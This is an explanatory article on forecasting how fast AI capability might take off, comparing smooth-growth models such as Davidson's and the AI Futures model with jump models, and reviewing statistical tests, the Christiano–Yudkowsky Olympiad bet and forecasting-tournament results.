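Suppose the chance that a model learns some skill in training rises from 10 percent to 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent as a developer builds larger models. The success rate over many runs at each size would climb steadily, but a developer who trains only one model at each size would see some failures and then, probably, a sudden success. The new model would have a skill that the last one lacked, even though the chance of learning it had risen smoothly. Forecasters could estimate that chance by repeating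 the training many times at each size, which is affordable for small models but far too expensive for the largest ones.

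## How do takeoff forecasts handle jumps in practice?

Forecasters can simulate a takeoff thousands of times, although they can't repeat the training of the largest AI models many times. A simulation can produce sudden breakthroughs only if someone has built them in, and most of the forecasting models below leave them out.

### From a smooth curve to a step

*Modelling Continuous Progress*, a forum post, describes a small model in which one number determines how sudden the takeoff is. The post starts from an equation in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which intelligence, I, improves at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If a constant effort c has so far produced exponential growth, resistance must fall as 1/I, and the rate is cI. An AI that works on itself adds its own intelligence to the effort, so the rate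 becomes (c + I) × I, or cI + I².

In Bostrom's version, the I² term switches on at the moment when AI becomes able to improve itself. The post phases it in:

dI/dt = cI + s × f(I) × I²

f(I) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −d × (I − A) ) )

Here A is the level of intelligence that counts as AGI, and s is the strength of self-improvement. The function f is the share of an AI's intelligence that it can usefully apply to improving itself. It rises from near 0 to near 1 along an S-shaped logistic curve centred on A. The parameter d sets the curve's steepness, from a gentle rise when d is low to a step when d is infinite.

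In the post's main runs, AI reached AGI at time 1.5 when d was 0.5, but only after time 2 when f was a step. The gentle curve reaches AGI sooner because AI helps a little from the beginning. The equation gives similar times, 1.53 and 2.08, starting from I = 1 with c and s at 1 and A at 8. On the gentle curve, growth is 50 percent faster than the old trend at time 1.24, so anyone tracking the trend has a warning for the last fifth of the time before AGI. With a step, progress up to AGI is the same as in a world where AI never improves itself, so data on past progress could not reveal the step in advance.

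The step instantly raises the growth rate of intelligence from 1 to 9, but intelligence itself doesn't skip any values, which makes this a change of drift rather than a jump. The model also has no random term, so each choice of settings gives exactly one path.

The post also applies Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. It sets s to 5 and A to 3, and scales time so that output at first doubles about every 23 years. The gentlest curve gives doublings of about 9, 4 and 1 years, which passes the test. With a step, the doubling time stays at 23 years until AGI and then falls to about a year, which fails the test. These settings were only the second set the post tried, so they show that the model can reproduce Christiano's picture, but not that the picture is likely. Takeoff speed also depends heavily on s. With s at 0.1, takeoff was much slower even when self-improvement arrived fairly abruptly.

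*Mathematical Models of Progress* notes that the model leaves out a world where improvements become exponentially harder, so that AI moves growth to a faster exponential instead of sending it towards infinity. A different f could represent this, for example one that falls as 1/I above A. The self-improvement term would then grow only in proportion to I, and growth would settle at a higher constant rate.

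### A separate branch for discontinuity

Researchers in the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project treat jumps as a separate question. They link questions about AI in a large diagram, where the answer to one changes the probabilities of the answers to others. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes the part of the diagram about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), machines that can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing that people do.

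One branch of the diagram covers whether capability will jump around high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Another covers whether feedback will cause an intelligence explosion, in which the graph of progress becomes almost vertical over a large range. The researchers interpret Yudkowsky as expecting both, Christiano as expecting only the explosion, and Hanson as expecting neither.

In the diagram, the cause of a jump to HLMI depends on whether hardware or software is the last thing missing. If it is hardware, capability jumps only if a system with slightly too little computing power is far less capable than HLMI. If it is software, the jump can come from a "missing gear", a part without which the rest doesn't work. A likely example is a computer emulation of a whole brain, since an emulation that is 99 percent finished presumably has far less than 99 percent of the brain's abilities. Spare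 hardware makes a jump from another cause larger, but it doesn't cause one by itself, because developers could use it up gradually.

If no gear is missing, the answer depends on how many breakthroughs remain. The researchers tentatively call fewer than ten "few" and 10 to 100 "intermediate", and assume that all are about the same size. With four left, each would cover about a quarter of the remaining distance, and with fifty, about 2 percent. Assuming similar sizes rules out heavy tails. If breakthroughs varied in size as much as the financial returns that Silverberg and Verspagen studied, one of the fifty could cover about as much distance as the other 49 together.

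In the explosion branch, an explosion can happen through software or hardware. The software path requires that the difficulty of further improvements doesn't rise steeply, that there is no ceiling just above human level, and that progress is limited by intelligence rather than by slow physical processes. Either kind of explosion makes economic growth roughly hyperbolic. Without one, the economy moves to a new constant growth rate. The Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions alone would suggest a doubling time of perhaps days to weeks at that new rate, and the researchers then adjust this estimate for how hard further improvements are.

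The project estimates the probabilities of different scenarios instead of a single takeoff date. Its uncertainty comes from unanswered questions, such as whether AI still lacks one key component (a "missing gear"). It can represent a jump to or from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but not one that happens by chance years earlier.

### Smooth curves with unknown numbers

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model has no such branch. It tracks "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. As the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains, Davidson used the human brain as a comparison to estimate how much effective compute AGI needs. He then divided AI research into many tasks and estimated the gap in effective compute between automating 20 percent of them and automating them all. Each newly automated task adds to research effort, which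 improves the software and makes it possible to automate the next task.

That gap plays much the same role as d in the smaller model. If it is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years, or less once automation speeds up research. If it is 100-fold, the transition takes two years at most, and a missing gear would correspond to almost no gap. Davidson's main result, according to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, is that it takes about three years to go from AI that can do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

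Sarma and colleagues write that the model's output depends mostly on how fast and how far research can be automated, that both are highly uncertain, and that nobody has systematically replicated the model. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040, but newer data on computing power and algorithms move that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines what happens if AI does all AI research while the stock of hardware stays fixed. The analysis needs only ordinary software improvements that feed back into research, and they state that it doesn't depend on any discontinuous jump in capability. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill), also from the research group Forethought, treats software as one of three possible feedback loops.

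In their simplest example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. The same hardware can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them, and the doubling after that takes four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. If the next doubling takes three papers, they need a month and a half. Each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and all the doublings, including the first, take eight months in total.

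The parameter r measures this as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If S is the level of software, and AI's research output is proportional to S, the definition implies:

dS/dt = k × S<sup>2 − 1/r</sup>

Here k is a constant. This is Roodman's equation for world output with B equal to 1 − 1/r, so growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

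| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for a 32-fold gain | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 9.9 months | 53 months |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 7.3 months | 25 months |
| 1 | The same | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 3.5 months | 4.8 months |
| 2.4 | 33% shorter | 2.6 months | 3.0 months |

For image recognition, Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for four other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1, but the image-recognition study measured the efficiency of training systems, not of running them, and used the number of researchers as a proxy for research effort. Across the image-recognition range alone, a thousandfold gain could take anywhere from three months to two years, even though every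 path in the table is smooth.

The feedback loop may also be limited by the computing power that experiments need and by the time it takes to train a new system, which can be months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that accelerating growth would probably end once each turn of the loop can't get any shorter. Nobody knows how efficient software can ultimately become. In a forum discussion of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of the two accepted that the uncertainty about this limit is much wider than the range in their simulations.

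The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, models the period from today's systems to superintelligence. The model's inputs include METR's time horizons, the growth of computing power and research staff, and estimates of "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The model first extends the trend in time horizons until AI can replace a company's entire programming staff, a milestone called the automated coder. It then estimates how long AI needs to match the best human researchers in taste, and how fast AI improves itself after that. A fast takeoff usually requires taste to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find.

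With the settings of Eli Lifland, another member of the group, the model gives a 26 percent chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within one year and a 43 percent chance that it follows within three. Lifland raises these to 30 and 60 percent, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and the wider economy. If research sped up only through better taste, each doubling of its speed would take 20 percent longer than the last in the median case, but the doublings get shorter in 38 percent of the simulations.

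Much of the uncertainty about dates comes from not knowing whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR, in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), pointed out that the parameter for this could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model doesn't separate research taste from engineering, so it forecasts when AI will automate research but not the takeoff afterwards.

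A forecast depends on the form of the model as well as its settings. The group's earlier model, published in April 2025, put a similar coding milestone about five years sooner than the December version did, and the new version gave only a 9 percent chance of reaching it by the earlier model's median date. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The group says corrections of this kind changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. Running one model many times with different settings doesn't capture this uncertainty.

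### One draw at the start, or a new draw every year

In Davidson's model and the AI Futures Project's, forecast dates vary between runs because the parameters are uncertain. Each run draws a value for every parameter at the start and then follows the smooth path those values produce, without further randomness. Roodman's model, by contrast, adds new random shocks throughout the run.

Whether capability rises smoothly or jumps affects how much warning people get, even when two forecasts give the same range of dates. Suppose that AI may cross a threshold after 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 years, each with a probability of 20 percent. In the smooth version, capability rises at a constant but unknown rate. Anyone who measures it accurately after one year can work out the rate and the date, and so has between one and nine years of warning.

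In the random version, capability stays flat until a jump carries it over the threshold on one of those five dates. An observer learns nothing new in the first year, and just before the second year ends, the chance of an imminent crossing is still 20 percent. If no jump has happened, the chance is 25 percent just before the fourth year ends and 33 percent just before the sixth. It reaches 100 percent only just before the tenth year ends.

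An uneventful year should therefore change the two forecasts differently. It would rule out the earliest dates in the smooth version, because they required unusually fast progress from the start, but every remaining date, including the next one, would still be possible in the random version.

Unknown parameters give this warning only if they affect the path early enough. In *Modelling Continuous Progress*, a very steep f is hidden until AGI. The trend in time horizons has a milder form of the same problem. If the first doubling takes four months and later ones take just as long, the horizon grows about a thousandfold in 40 months. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite in those 40 months. After three doublings, the accelerating trend is only about five weeks ahead. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wider than three doublings,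 so it would be hard to tell the two trends apart from a few such measurements.

Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR might give up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost much more to build and test. There might then be no way to tell whether horizons were growing at a steady rate or shooting upwards. METR has since added longer tasks, which postpones the problem.

### Adding a jump

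Kokotajlo also asked whether the model should include a yearly percentage chance that a new paradigm changes the slope of the trend. This would be a random event in the drift, and it is easy to add a jump in level at the same time. If h is the number of times the horizon has doubled, a simple version is:

dh = m × g(h) dt + dJ

The function g is the smooth pace that the model already calculates, and m starts at 1. In each simulated month, a random draw determines whether a new paradigm arrives. If one does, J adds the paradigm's immediate gain to h, and m rises if the paradigm also speeds up later progress.

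Suppose the automated coder is eight doublings away and each doubling takes four months. The smooth model then predicts a wait of 32 months. After a year, three doublings are complete and five remain.

| What happens after a year | Further wait |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 20 months |
| The pace doubles | 10 months |
| The horizon jumps by three doublings | 8 months |
| Both of these | 4 months |
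| The horizon jumps by five doublings | None |

If a new paradigm had a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, one would arrive within the original 32 months in about a quarter of the runs. There would still be time to react to a change of pace, but not to a large enough jump in level.

A forecaster who adds a jump term to the measured trend can also count jumps twice, because the trend already includes the effect of past ones. METR's record covers about seven years and includes at least one plausible jump, the arrival of reasoning models, which was worth about nine months of progress on Epoch AI's index. One such jump every seven years would account for about a tenth of the trend, so the forecaster should reduce the drift by a tenth when adding the jump term.

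A single jump is weak evidence of how often jumps happen. If jumps arrive at random, seeing one jump in seven years is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with rates from one every 280 years to four every five years. Past jumps in other technologies could narrow this range, but only if AI jumps about as often as those technologies did. The jumps that AI Impacts counted are easy to put into such a model because they are already measured in years of progress, though a jump of ten years' progress would be enormous in AI.

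The size of jumps is even harder to set. Suppose jumps worth at least nine months of progress occur once every seven years, and a threshold is three years of progress away. To cross it at once, a jump must be at least four times the nine-month minimum. If jump sizes follow a Pareto distribution, a jump that large comes every 28 years on average if α is 1, and every 1,800 years if α is 4. The record of AI progress is too short to show which value of α is closer to the truth.

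Better estimates would need a dated record of new methods, including unpublished and failed ones, with gains expressed in effective compute. Developers would have to test each method at several scales, because some gains, like the Transformer's, grow with computing power. Frequent measurements would also help distinguish one large advance from several moderate ones.

To measure the drift, Kokotajlo would like a good study every six months of how much AI speeds up programmers. METR expects rough estimates of that speed-up to narrow the forecasts more than time horizons can. Laboratories are in the best position to collect both kinds of data. Sarma and colleagues want them to monitor the automation of their own research in a standard format, but think competition may make laboratories reluctant to share the results.

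## Which side overestimates rare events, and how could one tell?

Forecasters have little data on how often AI progress jumps, so they fall back on their general sense of how often unlikely things happen. In the 2021 discussions, each side accused the other of overestimating rare events. According to the LessWrong commenter, each side thinks the other puts too much faith in a route to a threshold that hardly ever works. The accusations would be harder to understand if the rare event were the arrival of AGI, as it first appears to be, because it isn't clear which side expects AGI sooner.

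### Failed start-ups and the next Steve Jobs

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the gradualists' complaint. If he accepted a probability above 5 percent for the kind of leap that Yudkowsky and Bensinger described, he didn't see how to avoid doing the same for the claims of countless start-ups that say they are about to revolutionise an industry. Many of those claims also sound plausible and depend on physical facts that outsiders don't know. He gave the example of Thiel, an extremely successful investor who had backed many companies with grand plans for physical technology. Karnofsky didn't think any of them had come close to carrying out those plans, though some had made money from something much less exciting.

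Yudkowsky asked why Steve Jobs, who could offer a successor almost unlimited money, had not found anyone with 90 percent of his taste in product design. Yudkowsky thought he had made the same mistake himself by assuming that if one person like him existed, there must be many near-equivalents. He had spent years writing essays to bring them up to his level, and he considered the plan largely a failure. He suggested that such people are rare because becoming one requires passing many all-or-nothing thresholds at once.

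The commenter suspected that gradualists estimate odds by smoothing, which statisticians call kernel density estimation. Suppose a thousand managers take a test, one scores 100 and nobody else scores above 60. A statistician who spreads each score evenly over the 10 points on either side of it will expect the next thousand managers to include, on average, half a person between 90 and 100. That estimate is reasonable if ability varies smoothly, but if a score of 100 needs a rare combination of things to go right, the next hundred thousand managers may include nobody in that range.

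The two examples therefore concern different terms of the model. A start-up with a grand plan is trying to leap over a barrier, so its failure is evidence about the rate of large jumps. Someone looking for another Jobs assumes that a search can approach a known success gradually, so a failed search is evidence about diffusion. Both complaints can be right, since large leaps may be rare and there may also be no intermediate positions. In that case, the threshold takes longer to reach than either side expects.

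The Jobs example is weak evidence, though. When Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, asked for a source, Yudkowsky said he was relying on his memory of a conversation. Ngo added that Apple's share price looked very healthy under Jobs's successor, Tim Cook. One reader thought that another Jobs probably existed but that Apple could not verify this without handing over control of a trillion-dollar company.

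Carl Shulman, who also took part, thought ordinary statistics could explain the shortage, because people who are extreme in several ways at once are very rare. Suppose the job needs someone in the top thousandth on each of three unrelated abilities. Among 8 billion people, 8 million reach that level on any one ability, but only about eight reach it on all three. A gradualist who did this calculation would have expected few candidates.

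Christiano didn't think the example had much to do with AI, because he predicts progress in a technology from past progress in technology, not from differences between people. Yudkowsky suspected that gradualists decide which cases count only after they know the result. One could suspect the same of anyone who explains away a failed start-up. The remedy for both is to name the cases in advance and count them.

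### What quiet years rule out

Karnofsky didn't say how many start-ups he had in mind, and the number matters. If each has a 5 percent chance of success, there is a 36 percent chance that 20 in a row will all fail. It takes 59 in a row to bring that chance below 5 percent.

If jumps arrive at random at a rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e<sup>−λn</sup>. That chance falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3, so at the 95 percent confidence level, n years without a jump are compatible with any rate up to about 3/n a year.

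| Years without a jump | Highest compatible rate | Chance of a jump in the next ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | One every 3.3 years | 95% |
| 20 | One every 6.7 years | 78% |
| 60 | One every 20 years | 39% |
| 300 | One every 100 years | 10% |

Sixty years is most of the history of AI research. Even if no jumps had occurred in that time, the rate could still be as high as 5 percent a year. That figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate of the rate. Sixty years without a jump are 15 times as likely if jumps come once in 200 years on average as if they come once in 20, so such a record would favour the lower rate.

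A gradualist can count more years without a jump by pooling technologies. Ten fields over 30 years give 300 field-years, which would limit the rate to about one jump a century in each field. This limit holds for AI only if all ten fields jump as often as AI does, which proponents of the jump view deny.

In a related argument from the 2021 sessions, Christiano said that batteries, solar panels, computers and microscopes improve year after year without surprises, so anyone who expected leaps everywhere would be wrong nearly all the time. He inferred that Yudkowsky must also expect most years to be boring.

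Suppose Anna gives a jump a 1 percent chance each year and Ben gives it 5 percent. After 60 years without a jump, the evidence favours Anna by a factor of about 12. A jump in the next year would cut this to 2.4, because one jump cancels about 39 years without one. Anna can therefore look like the better forecaster for decades even if Ben has the right rate.

If Yudkowsky keeps both random terms, as the commenter suspected, he expects the same uneventful years for batteries as Christiano does, so those years are no evidence about which of them is right.

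### Many moderate gains or one enormous one

Judging jumps is harder still when their sizes have a heavy tail. Suppose a field gains 1 unit a month on average. An exceptional year might have a single month of at least 14 units, or two months of at least 7 each. If monthly gains are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the year with two large months is about 10<sup>21</sup> times as likely as the year with one enormous month. If gains follow a Pareto distribution with the same average and an α of 1.5, the year with one enormous month is about six times as likely as the other.

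When contributions follow a heavy-tailed distribution, an unusually large total usually comes from one contribution much larger than the rest, and this becomes more likely as the total grows. Probabilists call this the principle of a single big jump. If the tail is light, a single enormous contribution is so improbable that an unusually large total nearly always comes from many moderately large ones.

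The principle makes averages unreliable. One reader of a related discussion proposed judging Christiano's view of crowded fields by the returns on all start-ups, including failures. If start-ups as a group earned 100 percent while the rest of the economy earned 5 percent, the view would be wrong, but a start-up return of 10 percent would look like ordinary compensation for risk. This test is better than looking only at winners, but if returns have a heavy tail, the average depends mostly on whether the sample happens to include one of the few enormous successes.

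Epoch AI's capabilities index allows a rough check of AI's record. The largest of its 17 steps, the 6.6 points from o1-mini, made up 18 percent of the total rise. If step sizes had an exponential tail, the largest of 17 would make up about 20 percent on average, so no step stands out in the way the principle would lead us to expect under a very heavy tail. But a Pareto distribution with an α of 2 would also give about 18 percent, so 17 steps are too few to tell a light tail from a moderately heavy one.

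### A statistical test for jumps

Some tests look for jumps in the path itself. One of them compares two ways of adding up the variation in a series of changes r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>n</sub>, once the drift has gone:

realised variance = r<sub>1</sub>² + r<sub>2</sub>² + … + r<sub>n</sub>²

bipower variation = (π/2) × ( |r<sub>1</sub>| |r<sub>2</sub>| + |r<sub>2</sub>| |r<sub>3</sub>| + … + |r<sub>n−1</sub>| |r<sub>n</sub>| )

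The econometricians Ole Barndorff-Nielsen and Neil Shephard introduced bipower variation in 2004. It multiplies the absolute size of each change by that of the next, adds up the products, and scales the total by π/2. Realised variance is the sum of the squared changes. If the process is pure diffusion, both estimate the same total variance. A jump adds its full square to the realised variance, but it enters the bipower variation only in products with the changes just before and after it, which are tiny if the measurements are close together. A realised variance much larger than the bipower variation is therefore evidence of a jump.

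Suppose diffusion contributes a variance of 100 over some period, and there is also one jump of 10 units. The table gives the expected sums, with a small correction for the missing product at the end of the series. The last column gives the approximate standard error of the gap if there were no jump.

| Measurements | Realised variance | Bipower variation | Gap | Standard error without a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
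| 10 | 200 | 166 | 34 | 25 |
| 100 | 200 | 123 | 77 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 102 | 98 | 0.8 |

The jump is unmistakable with 10,000 measurements and still clear with 100. With ten, the gap is only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

The AI index has only 17 records in more than three years. They are unevenly spaced, each contains measurement error, and the drift the test must remove may have changed.

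The most likely jump in the record is also hard for the test to detect, because it was spread over two consecutive steps, o1-mini and o1, of 6.6 and 6.0 points. Before any correction for drift, their squares add about 80 to the realised variance. But the bipower variation multiplies the two steps together, and the resulting term alone adds 62. The test would therefore count most of the burst as diffusion, because the advance came in two releases instead of one.

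### The Olympiad bet

Resolved forecasts are another way to compare the two sides, but Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find suitable ones. Yudkowsky thought a four-year doubling of the world economy before the end of the world was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano was willing to bet on this, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly collect his winnings until just before the world ended.

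Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement that would resolve sooner, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for school students. In early 2022, after an exchange the previous November, Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, with credibility rather than money at stake. He gave a chance of at most 8 percent that an AI built before the contest would reach gold-medal standard under the usual time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent.

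In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. Neither model solved the sixth, which was the hardest under a rule Christiano had set in advance. He had given only a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem. On the page for the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one participant had agreed to settle the bet based on a credible public announcement. According to a comment under Christiano's post, the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result.

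Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so the medal should double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who gave Yudkowsky's outlook a 30 percent chance of being the better guide should raise that to 46 percent. Without a gold medal, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1. Christiano described the two possible updates as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky and an eighth of a bit for himself. He expected to raise his own probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 percent, which also roughly doubles the odds.

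One commenter thought a factor of two was far too much, given how little time either man had spent on the question, and suggested 1.05 instead. Christiano agreed that a small update would be reasonable. He believed that most people in deep learning would have given a probability above 16 percent. Someone who had said 50 percent would have beaten Yudkowsky by a factor of three without necessarily believing in jumps.

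The gold medals were a surprise relative to both forecasts, but faster drift than expected can also cause a surprise. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals reflected incremental progress, mainly in reliability. On a difficulty scale kept by the coach of the American team, the five solved problems rated between 5 and 25, and the unsolved one rated 50. By May 2025, a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from a similar American contest. In 2024, Google's specialised system AlphaProof solved four of the six Olympiad problems, including one rated 40.

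The 2025 contest was also unusual in having five problems rated 25 or below, which only one other contest since 2000 had. There was little between what AI could already do and a problem far beyond it. The new models therefore had little chance to show new abilities, so Epoch AI doesn't rule out that they had some.

A medal is also an all-or-nothing score, so steady gains in reliability could quickly turn an unlikely gold into a likely one.

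Christiano had warned in advance that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. The factor of two compares two people's forecasts, not jump and diffusion models. If a model with jumps and a model with fast drift had both assigned gold a probability of 16 percent, the medals would not have changed the odds between them.

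### What forecasting panels got wrong

Larger panels were also surprised by AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. According to the institute's announcement of the full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, who have proven records of accurate forecasting. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI later achieved.

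| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four questions were independent, they would together favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But faster progress in language models would raise all four results at once, and if the questions amount to one question asked four times, the factor is closer to 3. Counting correct forecasts therefore overstates the evidence when a single cause could make them all come true.

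Both the superforecasters and the experts overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Someone who expected more change would have done better on AI but worse on climate technology, so these results don't show a general tendency to underrate or overrate unlikely events.

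People who forecast only a year ahead came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of 421 people, most with some experience in AI. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 percent, and the actual best was 40.7 percent. Their forecasts were too high for a test of software repairs (88 percent forecast, 80.9 percent actual) and too low for a test of cyber skills (62 percent forecast, 82 percent actual). Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later.

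The same forecasters expected the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it grew 4.8-fold. This looks more like a mistake about drift than a missed jump, because the companies were already selling these products and sold far more of them.

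A very small test can make an ordinary improvement look like a jump. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a late-2025 survey about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

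GPT-5.2 had apparently made years of progress in weeks, but a reader pointed out that there were only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. At the 95 percent level, a score of five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12 to 62 percent, and a score of one with anything up to 32 percent. The two ranges overlap, so these scores alone can't establish a jump. The years of progress were also measured against the experts' forecast, whereas AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as a departure from the past trend.

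In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. The rules do well on such questions for the same reason that Anna beats Ben in quiet years. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the rule that extended the trend either.

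Accuracy on the resolved questions also did not show whose long-run forecasts to trust, because the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, despite their different records on AI. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, which may be too late to help if takeoff comes first.
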